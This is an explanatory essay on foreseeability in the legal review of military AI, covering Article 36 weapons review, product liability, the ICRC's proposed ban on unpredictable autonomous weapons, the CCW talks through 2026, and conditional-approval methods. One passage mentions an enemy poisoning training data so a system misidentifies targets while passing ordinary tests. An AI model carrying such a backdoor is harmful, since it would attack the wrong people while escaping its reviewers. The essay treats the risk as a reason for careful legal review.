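# Foreseeable effects as a requirement in the legal review of AI

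## Legal review and the effects it asks about

Weapons review is a state's legal check of a new weapon before its armed forces use it. Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for the harm their defective products cause. Both depend on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the reviewer's or the maker's position could have anticipated an effect. A state must consider what a missile will do in ordinary use before fielding it, while a court hearing a claim over a collapsed ladder may have to decide afterwards what the ladder's maker should have expected.

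Both bodies of law developed around objects with one function. Artificial intelligence fits them less well, and general-purpose AI, meaning a model that can do many kinds of task and was not built for one stated function, fits them worst. The difficulty is easiest to see by comparison with an ordinary weapon, for which the law's requirements are fairly clear.

### Article 36

The duty to review weapons is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict and includes rules on distinguishing civilians from fighters and on proportionate harm. The duty appears in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. When a state party studies, develops, acquires or adopts “a new weapon, means or method of warfare”, it must determine whether the Protocol, or other international law that binds that state, would forbid using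 it “in some or all circumstances”.

The words "some or all" matter because few weapons are unlawful in all circumstances. *New capabilities in warfare* (2013), an article on reviewing modern weapons, gives examples of the different ways the law restricts them. A treaty bans biological weapons outright. Lasers are generally lawful, but states have banned those designed to blind people permanently. Incendiary weapons are also lawful, but aircraft may not drop them on a military target located within a concentration of civilians. To apply this last kind of rule, a reviewer has to know how troops will use the weapon as well as what it is made of.

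The treaty binds only its parties. Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, counted 174 of them, found at least twenty states with a review procedure, and concluded that most states probably had none. The United States and Israel are not parties but review weapons as national policy. Some lawyers think the duty binds all states. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), the main guidance on the subject, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reasons that a state which may not use illegal weapons has to find out which ones are illegal. Goussac and Liivoja added another ground in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* in July 2026. Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions obliges states to “ensure respect” for IHL, and they argue that a state that fields a military AI system without checking it has skipped a reasonable step towards that. Their argument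 matters for software because Article 1 does not mention a “new weapon” and continues to apply once a system is in service.

The ICRC wants a state that makes its own weapons to review them at the design stage, again while testing prototypes, and in any case before it signs a production contract. A state that buys weapons should finish its review before it signs the purchase agreement, and it cannot simply adopt the seller's opinion or another country's. "New" means new to the state concerned, so a rifle used elsewhere for thirty years still needs a review by its next buyer. A modified weapon may also need one. McClelland (2003) was the British Army lawyer who reviewed the forces' land equipment. His paper, *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36*, treats a modified weapon as new if its capability has changed, but not if it has only become lighter to carry.

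The reviewer first looks for a treaty or customary rule about that type of weapon. If there is none, the general rules apply. They forbid weapons that are of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires, or that may be expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. The proportionality rule forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Commanders usually apply that rule at the time of an attack, but the ICRC wants reviewers to consider it in advance, as far as the weapon's characteristics, expected use and foreseeable effects allow.

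Outsiders rarely see how states review weapons. When states negotiated the Protocol, some proposed an international body to vet weapons, but the proposal failed. McClelland thought it deserved to fail because states would never hand over the performance data such a body would need. Each state therefore runs its own procedure and may keep the findings to itself. Public knowledge of how reviewers decide whether an effect is foreseeable comes mostly from guidance and a few practitioners, and is more about what reviewers should do than about their actual practice.

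### Normal use and misuse

No reviewer can examine everything a soldier might do with a weapon. A soldier could, for example, use an approved rifle to kill a prisoner. *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977*, by Pilloud, de Preux and colleagues, which the ICRC published in 1987, gives the standard answer by limiting the duty to a weapon's “normal or expected use”. A state need not “foresee or analyse all possible misuses of a weapon”, because people can misuse almost any weapon unlawfully. The ICRC later repeated this passage in its own guide.

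As far as anyone can tell, practice follows the rule. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2017) described a national committee that considers only the normal and foreseen use of a weapon. If the committee finds that a particular use would be unlawful, it records this in its advice and recommends suitable doctrine and training. McClelland applied much the same test under the name "normal intended use".

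Reviewers who consider only normal use must still predict how troops will use the weapon, so the limit excludes less than it may seem to. They cannot rely on the manufacturer's brochure alone. The ICRC insists that legality depends on how forces are likely to use the weapon on the battlefield as well as on its design or intended purpose. If an army plans to fire a weapon into towns, its reviewer cannot assess it as though crews would fire it only across open desert.

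Limiting the review to normal use does not excuse malfunctions. If a trained crew fires a shell correctly and it goes astray, the harm it does still occurs in normal use, which is why the ICRC's list of things to examine includes failure rates. It is harder to tell misuse from normal use with a general-purpose system than with a shell, because people may disagree about whether a user's odd request was misuse.

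### Product liability

Unlike weapons review, which binds the state in advance, product liability binds the manufacturer after someone is injured. The injured person sues for money, and the court typically asks whether the product was defective and whether the defect caused the harm. Manufacturers do not need a court's approval before they sell, so the law influences design mainly through their wish to avoid paying damages later.

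In product liability law, foreseeability can be part of the definition of a defect. Many American courts call a design defective when a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks. European courts ask how much safety the public is entitled to expect, taking into account the uses a maker could reasonably foresee. These include some uses the maker would discourage, such as standing on a chair or opening a paint tin with a screwdriver, and a manufacturer who ignores them may be liable for the resulting harm. Product liability therefore covers more misuse than weapons review does.

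Foreseeability can also form part of fault. Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm, so the claimant has to show that a careful maker would have foreseen the danger. Strict liability, which does not require carelessness, removes that burden, but foreseeability may still matter to the defence. Some legal systems, including that of the European Union, have allowed a development-risk defence, which lets a manufacturer avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. When the evidence is thin, the injured person loses in a negligence claim, but the manufacturer loses if it relies on this defence.

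### Three questions in one word

People who disagree about whether an effect was foreseeable are often answering different questions. One may be asking what kind of effect somebody could foresee, another how likely it had to be, and a third whose foresight counts. Some old negligence cases separate these questions quite well.

In 1951 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided *Bolton v Stone*. A batsman had hit a cricket ball out of the ground, and it struck a woman in the road. Balls had left the ground perhaps six times in about thirty years. Anyone could foresee that another might, and what type of injury it could cause, but the claim failed because the judges thought the chance so small that a reasonable club need not have guarded against it.

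The *Wagon Mound* case came ten years later. A ship of that name had leaked oil into Sydney harbour, and the oil caught fire and burned a wharf. The Privy Council in London, which heard Australian appeals at the time, accepted that a reasonable person would have expected the oil to foul the slipways. But on the evidence before it, nobody could have expected oil on water to burn. The wharf's owner lost because the damage was of a different kind from the damage that could have been foreseen. In 1966 the owners of ships damaged in the same fire brought their own claim to the same court and won, because the court reached different conclusions about how likely a fire was and whose knowledge counted. This time the evidence persuaded the judges that a competent ship's engineer would have known of a small but real risk of fire, and there had been no good reason to let the oil escape.

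Weapons review raises all three questions, with less case law to settle them. One concerns the kind of effect that must be foreseeable. It is easy to foresee that any weapon will sometimes kill a civilian, but much harder to foresee that a target-recognition system will mistake an ambulance for an armoured vehicle when snow covers the markings. Whether a reviewer has foreseen the ambulance's destruction depends on how specific a description the law requires, which Article 36 does not state.

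How likely an effect must be is also left open. The proportionality rule covers harm that an attacker may expect, but sets no percentage. The guidance is firmer on whose foresight counts. The ICRC wants military, medical, technical and environmental experts to contribute to a review, and the reviewing authority to have the power to order any tests it needs. On that view, a lawyer's ignorance is no excuse, and the standard is closer to what a state could have found out if it had tried.

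### A guided shell

A performance specification states in measurable terms what a system does and how often it fails under listed conditions. A reviewer who has one can answer these open questions with arithmetic and a fairly small amount of judgement.

Take an imaginary guided artillery shell with a circular error probable of 5 metres, which means that half the rounds land within 5 metres of the aim point. Assume that the misses scatter evenly in all directions and thin out with distance along a bell curve (a circular normal model). The chance that a round lands more than r metres away is then exp(−r²/2σ²), where σ measures the spread. Half the rounds miss by more than 5 metres, so the expression has to equal one half when r is 5. That fixes σ, and the formula simplifies to:

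chance of missing by more than r metres = 2^(−(r/5)²)

At 10 metres the exponent is −4, so 6.25% of rounds land farther out. At 15 metres it is −9, so about 0.2% do, or one round in 512.

The reviewer first checks for a specific ban. None covers ordinary explosive shells, provided that their fragments show up on an X-ray. The reviewer then asks whether crews can direct the shell at a military objective. McClelland starts with accuracy and judges it by the weapon's purpose, since nobody can reasonably expect artillery to be as precise as a sniper rifle. Unguided shells fired at long range can miss by a hundred metres or more, so an error of five metres passes easily.

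To judge whether forces can limit the effects, the reviewer also needs to know how far dangerous fragments travel from the point of impact. Suppose they travel 50 metres. A shell that misses by 15 metres can then hurt people 65 metres from the aim point, and only one round in 512 will throw dangerous fragments farther than that. The reviewer can now set a condition that commanders must count every civilian within 65 metres of the aim point as within the weapon's reach when judging proportionality. The condition should also mention volume of fire. Over a bombardment of 100 rounds, the chance that at least one throws dangerous fragments past 65 metres is about 18%, so long bombardments need a larger radius.

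No treaty sets one in 512 as an acceptable risk, and a stricter reviewer might want a much lower one. For this shell, that reviewer would still set nearly the same condition, because larger misses quickly become much less likely. The chance of missing by more than 20 metres is 2^−16, or one in 65,536, so moving the line from 65 metres to 70 makes the risk per round 128 times smaller.

That convenience disappears if the guidance sometimes fails. Suppose it fails in 2% of rounds and those shells land like unguided ones, typically a hundred metres off. Now a little over 2% of all rounds miss by more than 15 metres, and about 2% still miss by more than 20. Five extra metres of margin make almost no difference because guidance failures now cause nearly all of these misses. A sensible reviewer would ask for a change to the weapon, perhaps a fuse that stays unarmed when guidance is lost. The ICRC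 says the authority can either approve a weapon with restrictions on its use or withhold approval until the developer modifies it.

The ICRC and McClelland differ on where the restrictions belong. The ICRC would put them in the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may fire, or in standard operating procedures. McClelland regarded rules of engagement as specific to each operation and so outside the review, though he accepted that a reviewer could comment on what future ones should contain. He looked for safeguards in the "concept of use", the declared plan for how forces will use the weapon. He was also wary of figures from manufacturers, whose documents emphasise a weapon's strengths, so he wanted reports on tests of the final version, supplemented by computer modelling where live firing would cost too much.

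### What changes with military AI

Goussac and Liivoja start from the requirement in the shell example, that a reviewer must be able to foresee a capability's effects in its normal or expected use for the review to be meaningful. They then name four features of military AI that make this harder: breadth, iterative development, reliability and the role of industry. They base their argument on how the technology works and give no count of reviews that went wrong. They also think reviews remain essential and that states can adapt them.

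The plainest difference between AI and the shell is the range of uses. Armed forces use AI for targeting, command and sifting intelligence, so the relevant law extends to human rights law when there is no armed conflict, and to the law on self-defence when software informs a decision to use force. Whether a system is lawful often depends more on the circumstances of its use than on its design. Goussac and Liivoja conclude that a review should identify the conditions for lawful use rather than only classify a system as permitted or prohibited. The shell needed one such condition, but a system with dozens of uses may need many, including some for uses that nobody has thought of yet.

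Because AI systems are developed iteratively, the system in the field may differ from the one reviewed. Batches of shells vary a little, but suppliers retrain and update AI systems throughout their service, often under contracts that resemble a subscription more than a purchase. Somebody has to decide which updates make the system "new" again. McClelland's test of changed capability still makes sense in principle, but it is harder to apply to AI. A lighter shell casing clearly doesn't change the explosive, whereas a retrained model may behave differently in ways that its developer did not intend and has not noticed.

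Reliability bears most directly on foresight. Many AI systems are opaque, so engineers cannot trace how an input led to an output. They can also be brittle and perform worse under distribution shift, when troops use a system in conditions that differ from those in which developers trained or tested it. An enemy may also have tampered with the training data so that the system misidentifies certain targets but passes every ordinary test. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), written by the same two authors a year earlier, went further, stating that without an explanation of how a system reaches its outputs, foreseeing the consequences of its use can be difficult “if not impossible”. Opacity alone does not support so strong a claim, because a reviewer could in principle predict a shell's misses from test firings without understanding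 its electronics. The claim is more persuasive when a system is both opaque and brittle, because test results are then a poor guide to its behaviour in new conditions and reviewers have no explanation to use instead.

Private developers have much of the test data and most of the expertise, but the legal duty to review a weapon stays with the state. Trade secrets, fear of liability and security classification can keep the data from the reviewer, who may lack the technical training to interpret it anyway. In 2006 the ICRC told buyers to obtain all the relevant information about a weapon from the vendor before purchase. A buyer of artillery shells can do this by asking for a few numbers and firing some rounds to check them, but the vendor of a large AI model may not have equivalent numbers.

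## The view that a system with unpredictable effects must fail review

A reviewer who cannot get reliable figures for a weapon still has to decide whether to approve it. The ICRC holds that a weapon should fail review if nobody can predict its effects well enough. It developed this position over ten years for autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. Its proposal does not cover decision-support systems, which recommend targets and leave the decision to people.

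An autonomous weapon does not have to contain AI. Many warships carry guns that automatically detect and fire at incoming missiles, and most such weapons have used simple rules about speed and trajectory. The ICRC's argument therefore begins with a problem that predates machine learning.

### From a warning to a proposed ban

In April 2016 the ICRC (2016) told a UN meeting of experts that deploying a weapon with wholly or partly unpredictable effects would create “a significant risk that IHL will not be respected”. Without asking for a ban, it thought the risk might be too high to allow the weapon's use, or that states might reduce the risk by limiting the weapon's autonomy. A stationary missile-defence system that does one task in uncluttered surroundings could be predictable enough. The ICRC was more doubtful about a mobile system that searches for several kinds of target over a wide area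 for a long time.

In the same statement, the ICRC said that a reviewer under Article 36 must fully understand the weapon's capabilities and foresee its effects, notably through testing. Where the weapon itself takes over targeting, the reviewer needs a very high level of confidence. But the ICRC admitted that there were no standard methods for testing such weapons. It also asked what level of predictability the law requires, and did not answer.

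Five years later, the ICRC (2021) took a harder position and asked states for binding rules on autonomous weapons. Until then it had not said whether limits should be law, policy or shared good practice. It now wanted a prohibition on autonomous weapons whose effects “cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained”, another on those that target people, and strict limits on the rest. It considered the rules urgent partly because of the direction of military investment. Developers were turning to machine learning, and the ICRC expected future weapons to cover wider areas for longer, including in towns.

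The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper published in October 2025, gives the fullest legal argument. It proposes nearly the same rules as the ICRC did in 2021, and adds a detailed explanation of why, in the ICRC's view, existing law already supports them.

### Predictability and reliability

The position paper relies on both of these terms without formally defining them. The ICRC had defined them in an earlier report, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). Reliability there means how consistently a system works as intended, and so how often it fails. Predictability means knowing how the weapon will function, and with what effects, in any given circumstances of use. The report also separates a broad sense of predictability, which is knowing the outcome, from a narrow sense, which is knowing the process by which the system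 works.

An anti-personnel landmine shows why the ICRC wants these distinctions. A good mine is reliable because it explodes whenever something heavy enough presses on it. It is also predictable in the narrow sense, since anyone can understand the mechanism. But the soldier who lays it does not know who will step on it, or when, and so cannot predict the outcome. The ICRC makes the same point about loitering weapons that circle until they detect an enemy radar and then dive at it. The weapon may never mistake anything else for a radar, but its user does not know which radar it will hit or whether civilians will be nearby.

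Machine learning can also remove narrow predictability, because a trained network is often opaque, unlike the written rules of a missile-defence system. An autonomous weapon built on machine learning may therefore have two separate problems that need different remedies. Better explanations of the software would not solve the landmine's problem, which arises because the victim depends on what happens to pass.

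### All possible strikes

The legal argument starts from the almost undisputed general ban on weapons that forces cannot aim or whose effects they cannot limit, which lawyers call indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC holds that an autonomous weapon complies with this ban only if forces can use it lawfully in all of its normal or expected circumstances. Even if a weapon meets this test, an attack with it can be unlawful if a commander uses it in the wrong place.

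With most weapons, a commander picks a target and judges whether attacking it is lawful. The user of an autonomous weapon activates it, and it strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a target profile, a generalised description such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. At activation, the user does not know exactly what, where or when it will strike.

Somebody still has to make the legal judgement, and lawyers disagree about when an attack by such a weapon begins. The ICRC says it begins at activation, because IHL places its duties on people and the weapon needs no further human decision once it is running. The law on mines offers some support, because a 1996 protocol applies several of its rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay the mine. If the ICRC is right, commanders must assess every possible strike in advance, “whoever or whatever may trigger such strikes”,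 across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. They must also allow for any relevant change in circumstances they could reasonably foresee.

The ICRC only partly allows a commander to simplify this task by treating the whole operation as one attack and weighing its total military advantage against its total civilian harm. If several loitering weapons attack the radars of a single air-defence system, the commander may judge the advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack. If the strikes are unconnected, each has to be proportionate by itself. Otherwise the value of several good strikes could excuse one that killed many civilians for little military gain.

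Nobody can assess every possible strike if the possibilities are endless, so the ICRC concludes that commanders can do it only under strict constraints. A small calculation shows what the constraints achieve. Imagine a weapon that hunts army trucks and can strike repeatedly. Let d be the number of civilian vehicles that enter each square kilometre in an hour, and p the chance that the weapon mistakes any one of them for an army truck. If the vehicles arrive independently of one another and the mistakes are independent too, then over an area of A square kilometres and a period of T hours:

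chance of at least one mistaken strike = 1 − exp(−d × p × A × T)

Suppose two civilian vehicles arrive per square kilometre per hour and the weapon misidentifies one in a thousand as a target. The chance of a mistaken strike is about 0.2% if the weapon operates over one square kilometre for one hour, and about 26% if it operates over 25 square kilometres for six hours.

Now suppose the error rate is uncertain and could be as high as one in a hundred. In the small area, the chance of a mistake rises to about 2%, which a reviewer might still accept for an important enough target. In the large area, it rises to about 95%, so the same uncertainty about the software would be intolerable without tight limits on the system's use.

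The ICRC's proposed restrictions affect every term in this formula. Limits on area and duration reduce A and T, and keeping the weapon away from civilians reduces d. The ICRC would also confine autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as warships and tanks, which should reduce p. Its examples are a submarine, whose signature a merchant ship is unlikely to match, and a utility truck taken over by soldiers, which may look exactly like one carrying fleeing families.

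The formula also shows a difficulty for the ban. If no civilian can enter the area, d is zero, and so is the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, however opaque the software is. One may then ask why the law should forbid such a weapon everywhere rather than confine it to empty places. The ICRC replies in part that users who don't know what triggers a weapon cannot know which places are empty of triggers. Wounded and surrendering soldiers, whom IHL also protects, may also be present where civilians are not. These answers are good on most battlefields but weaker for a weapon that hunts warships on the high seas far from shipping lanes, where the ICRC itself thinks the risks are easier to manage.

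### What the reviewer must do

The ICRC holds that an autonomous weapon must be understandable, predictable and explainable to the weapons reviewer, because the reviewer has to anticipate how it will operate in normal or expected use. If it is not, the ICRC considers the weapon indiscriminate by nature and its use “tantamount to blind firing”.

Under this view, a state that wants a weapon must show that its effects are predictable enough, and a reviewer who cannot tell whether they are must refuse approval. The rule is stricter than it looks for software that keeps learning, because a weapon whose targeting changes needs a fresh review. If the change can happen during an attack, no reviewer could examine it in time.

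The ICRC believes that a rigorous review under existing law should already keep unacceptable weapons out of service and restrict many others. It still wants a new treaty because states disagree about what existing law requires, and because it does not think national reviews are enough by themselves.

Others would approve such weapons subject to conditions, and the ICRC responds by citing the history of landmines. States agreed to restrict mines in 1980 and adopted stricter rules in 1996, which required fencing and monitoring and limited how long some mines could stay live. Most states still thought these rules inadequate for anti-personnel mines and adopted a complete ban on them in 1997. The precedent shows that conditions may fail in practice. But a loitering weapon that destroys itself after an hour cannot kill a farmer years after the soldiers have left, as an old mine can. The comparison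 therefore supports strict time limits at least as well as it supports a ban. It offers little support for requiring that users be able to explain a weapon, because people always understood how mines worked.

### How much predictability is enough?

Predictability comes in degrees, and the ICRC accepted in 2019 that every autonomous weapon will be somewhat unpredictable because its surroundings trigger it. A ban on unpredictable weapons therefore needs a threshold, and the proposed one is the word "sufficiently". The position paper goes a little further by asking that users be able to predict effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty". This still doesn't give a number, and the 2016 question of how much predictability is necessary remains unanswered.

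Vagueness alone is not a decisive objection, because commanders already apply the proportionality rule, which has no numerical threshold either. Most people could also agree on the clear cases. A missile-defence gun on a warship would pass, and a weapon that rewrites its own target profile during an attack would fail.

The hard cases lie between them, and the ICRC's position on such cases is not entirely settled. Take a network that recognises tanks, which its developer trained and then froze before delivery. The ICRC's discussion of indiscriminate weapons is most concerned with machine learning that changes a weapon's functioning after an attack has begun, which this network cannot do. But its proposed rules list weapons that incorporate machine learning, without that qualification, as likely to have unpredictable effects, and this would include the frozen network. Much of the AI that armed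 forces might put into weapons is probably of this kind, so a treaty would have to settle the point.

The ICRC argues that the performance of a complex swarm can be known only through probability distributions, and that it is hard to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects. By that reasoning alone, the guided shell would fail review too, because its reviewer also had only a probability distribution. But the shell's distribution was better known. Its misses scattered around a point that the crew had chosen, and test firings could measure the scatter. A swarm's behaviour depends on what it meets, including an enemy who is trying to deceive it, so a distribution measured in trials may not apply in battle.

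### Reliable but opaque

Some systems might perform well in every trial although nobody can explain how they work. They would seem to fail under the ICRC's proposed wording, because a weapon has to be sufficiently explained as well as sufficiently understood and predicted.

Its defence of this requirement uses the example of an ordinary guided bomb. To judge whether an attack is lawful, a commander has to know that the bomb steers by satellite signals, because an enemy may send false ones. A hundred successful drops with genuine signals would not reveal this danger. Similarly, the user of an autonomous weapon has to know what its sensors measure and how darkness, weather or enemy deception might mislead them.

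This argument is persuasive about the need to know how a weapon can fail, but less so about the need to explain every output. The commander in the example needs to know that the bomb depends on satellites, but not how its guidance computer calculates a course. An engineer might establish that a camera-based system fails in fog without knowing how it labels a particular image. How much of this knowledge trials can provide for AI is a separate dispute.

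The ICRC also argued in 2021 that after an unlawful strike, investigators need to know why the weapon hit a particular person or object, or they may be unable to hold anyone to account. This is a serious concern, but it is about responsibility after the strike. A weapon could still hit military targets more consistently than the alternatives across its expected uses, even if investigators couldn't explain its rare mistakes.

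### Comparison with soldiers

Supporters of autonomous weapons often say that soldiers are unpredictable too. Frightened or angry soldiers sometimes shoot civilians, and a machine might comply with the law better than they do. If the law tolerates unpredictable soldiers, it seems odd to demand more predictability from a weapon.

The ICRC rejects the comparison between weapons and soldiers because people use weapons in either case. It would instead compare people who choose the targets they attack with people who activate a weapon without choosing its specific targets. It argues that the second arrangement worsens any difficulty commanders already have in anticipating the effects of an attack. Soldiers also differ from weapons legally because they have duties under IHL and can face trial for breaking them. States review weapons in advance partly because weapons have no such duties.

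The ICRC is right about which arrangements to compare, but that does not establish which one harms fewer civilians. It says autonomy makes the problem worse because of how the weapons function, but offers no figures from combat or trials to show this. Which arrangement harms fewer civilians could well depend on whether the weapon targets radars or people.

The missing evidence matters more because the law requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in their choice of weapons to minimise civilian harm. The ICRC infers that attackers may sometimes have to give up an autonomous weapon for one that lets a person intervene before the strike. The same rule could favour the autonomous weapon if there were good evidence that it would do less harm in a particular attack. A complete ban on a class of weapons would remove that option, which would be a drawback if such evidence appeared.

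### What states have done with the idea

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty whose protocols restrict blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. In 2023 they asked a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to draw up elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) “without prejudging its nature”, leaving open whether it would be legally binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and kept revising a draft.

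The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* adopted part of the ICRC's idea. It would prohibit the use of a lethal autonomous weapon if its effects in attack “cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL”. States should also ensure that the people responsible for using a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should ensure that a system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, for example through real-time machine learning, without human intervention.

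The draft repeats the Article 36 test for legal review and calls on states to review modifications that significantly affect targeting or a weapon's anticipated effects. It also recommends testing with realistic simulations so that people understand what a weapon can and cannot do in its expected use.

The main prohibition is weaker than what the ICRC wants. It covers uses of a weapon in particular circumstances, although another paragraph bars states from making or acquiring weapons they cannot use lawfully. It requires users to anticipate a weapon's effects but does not require anyone to explain how the weapon works. The phrase "as required by IHL" also ties the prohibition to existing law, and states disagree about what that law requires. A government that believes existing law permits an opaque weapon with good test results could therefore accept the prohibition and still field the weapon.

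The draft was provisional, and its preamble stated that nothing was agreed until everything was. According to a UN transcript, the group's chair later told a preparatory meeting that the experts had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At least one state, Turkey, qualified its consent, saying that the elements did not in themselves create new legal obligations, according to another UN transcript. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), thought that the report understated the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. By then more than 70 states supported using the group's work for that purpose, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

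The CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva was to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty, but it ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to do so. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers had prevented a mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing IHL already governs the technology. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

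The 128 parties agreed, as a compromise, that the expert group would spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument and that states would decide only afterwards whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the failure to agree a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. In the meantime, no treaty defines an unpredictable autonomous weapon, so each state's reviewers must decide whether the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons covers the weapon they are reviewing.

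## The view that conditions and repeated review are enough

Some lawyers would adapt the existing system of weapons review to AI, because a reviewer who cannot predict a weapon's effects everywhere may still be able to predict them in some conditions. They would approve an AI system for the conditions in which it has performed well, prohibit its use in others, and review it again when something changes. They would refuse approval only as a last resort.

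The wording of Article 36 supports this view, because the "some" in "some or all circumstances" would have little purpose if reviewers could only approve or reject. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) similarly argues that the law on choosing targets limits when, where and how forces may use autonomous weapons but does not support banning all of them. The view also has practical appeal because states can impose conditions now, without waiting for the CCW's parties to agree on a binding treaty, which they may never do.

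### Restriction before refusal

Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, defends this approach but shares many of the ICRC's worries about software that is opaque, unpredictable in new surroundings or still learning. A good record of distinguishing fighters from civilians may be "more luck than judgement" unless somebody can explain it. An enemy may also hack the software, or alter a school bus's appearance so that the system classifies it as a military transport.

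Because of these problems, Buchan places a heavy burden on the technical experts, who must satisfy the reviewer that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. The reviewer need not be an engineer but must understand the training and the test results well enough to judge what the experts say. If the experts do not satisfy the reviewer, Buchan suggests restricting the system to defence or to stable and predictable surroundings, or keeping it under direct human control for as long as it is deployed. The reviewer refuses approval only if such restrictions are technically impossible or inadequate.

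Article 36 does not mention a burden of proof. Buchan infers one from the reviewer's dependence on experts. This burden matters most when there is little evidence, because missing evidence counts against the system. The ICRC also puts the burden on the state. But if the state cannot show that a weapon is predictable enough, the ICRC would ban it, while Buchan's reviewer might still approve it for shooting down missiles over open sea.

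Some of these restrictions come close to rejecting the weapon. If a person has to approve every strike, the weapon is no longer autonomous in the usual sense, and the state has in effect approved a different weapon. That may be sensible, but a government that wanted the autonomous version would see little difference between this condition and a ban.

### The armed vehicle

Buchan illustrates conditional approval with an imaginary uncrewed vehicle that carries a machine gun and can select and attack targets using criteria its programmers set in advance. In tests, it accurately distinguishes combatants from civilians when it travels slowly over stable ground in good weather, but it is far less accurate at high speed on unstable ground in bad weather.

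The reviewer can approve the vehicle for some uses and not others. Buchan would have the reviewer turn the test results into a checklist for commanders, who would then deploy the vehicle only in conditions where it can comply with the rule of distinction. Before sending it out, a commander would check the planned speed, the terrain and the weather forecast. Buchan calls this a "dyadic" process because it has two participants, the reviewer, who knows how the vehicle performed in tests, and the commander, who knows what the battlefield looks like that day.

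The example has no figures, and a real reviewer would need more results. If speed, ground and weather can each be good or bad, there are eight combinations, and Buchan reports on two of them. The other six, such as a slow journey over rough ground in sunshine, are untested. A careful checklist would forbid those six as well as the combination that went badly, which is all a lax one would forbid. Buchan's aim of using the vehicle only where it can comply points towards the careful version.

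Conditions can also change after the commander has finished the checklist. Engineers can build a speed limit into the vehicle, but they can't control the weather, so a reviewer should also ask what the vehicle does if the weather worsens, and might require it to hold fire until a person takes over.

Buchan applies the same method to some decision-support systems. One is Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that, according to press and human rights reports, tracks people to their homes after the military has identified them as targets. Human operators then decide whether to attack. Buchan considers the system a "means of warfare", and so subject to review, because it directly assists targeting. Software that only maps terrain would not qualify.

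The danger comes from the system's purpose, since other people usually live in a target's home. Buchan would have reviewers warn commanders of the risk of excessive civilian harm, require a careful estimate of that harm before any strike, and prompt commanders to consider precautions such as waiting until fewer civilians are present. These conditions add less than the vehicle's checklist does, because IHL already requires commanders to weigh civilian harm and take precautions. A commander could not have known how the vehicle performs on rough ground without being told.

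### Matching functions to rules

A reviewer has to know what to test before writing a useful checklist. Copeland, a colonel and military lawyer in the Australian Defence Force, has developed a method for this, partly with the legal scholars Liivoja and Sanders, that starts from a gap in ordinary weapons review. A reviewer examining a rifle doesn't test whether it respects an enemy's surrender, because that is the soldier's job. When software takes over part of that job, somebody has to check whether the software can do it lawfully. Copeland's doctoral thesis, *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, concluded that the traditional process was insufficient for this reason.

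Copeland's remedy is an extra step, the functional review. As he explained in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024), the reviewer identifies the targeting functions a system performs, the IHL rules that govern each function, and the standard it must meet. The reviewer then obtains performance data and assesses the legal risk in each setting where forces expect to use the system. Testers run the system through realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations. The review also determines how much human control each function needs and who is responsible for it.

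Sanders and Copeland, in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), showed how much this adds by comparing two uses of a heavy machine gun. If a soldier fires the gun, the reviewer examines the weapon and its ammunition and leaves the soldier's conduct to other parts of the law. If the same gun defends a position autonomously, the reviewer has to examine the rules on civilians, precautions and surrender in detail. Sanders and Copeland propose recording the results in a matrix, with a line for each rule. For the autonomous gun, an illustrative version might begin like this:

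| What the gun does | Governing rule | What tests should measure |
|---|---|---|
| Classifies an approaching person as an attacker | Distinction between fighters and civilians | How often it misclassifies civilians, at different distances and in different light |
| Continues or stops firing | Ban on attacking people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight | How reliably it detects raised hands, dropped weapons and wounds |
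| Fires when bystanders may be near | Proportionality and precautions | How reliably it detects people behind or beside the target |

Testing would begin with the code, continue in simulation and finish with physical trials. This would let engineers fix some weaknesses before the design was final. If they could not fix a weakness, the reviewer could restrict the affected function or require a person to perform it.

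In another of Sanders and Copeland's invented cases, a drone can identify a military objective to the required standard from 300 metres, but only from 30 metres when smoke or cloud obscures the objective. The reviewer would therefore recommend restricting the drone's use for that task. Sanders and Copeland add that an autonomous system needs some control mechanism to handle such differences, which makes sense because a drone may fly into smoke long after launch.

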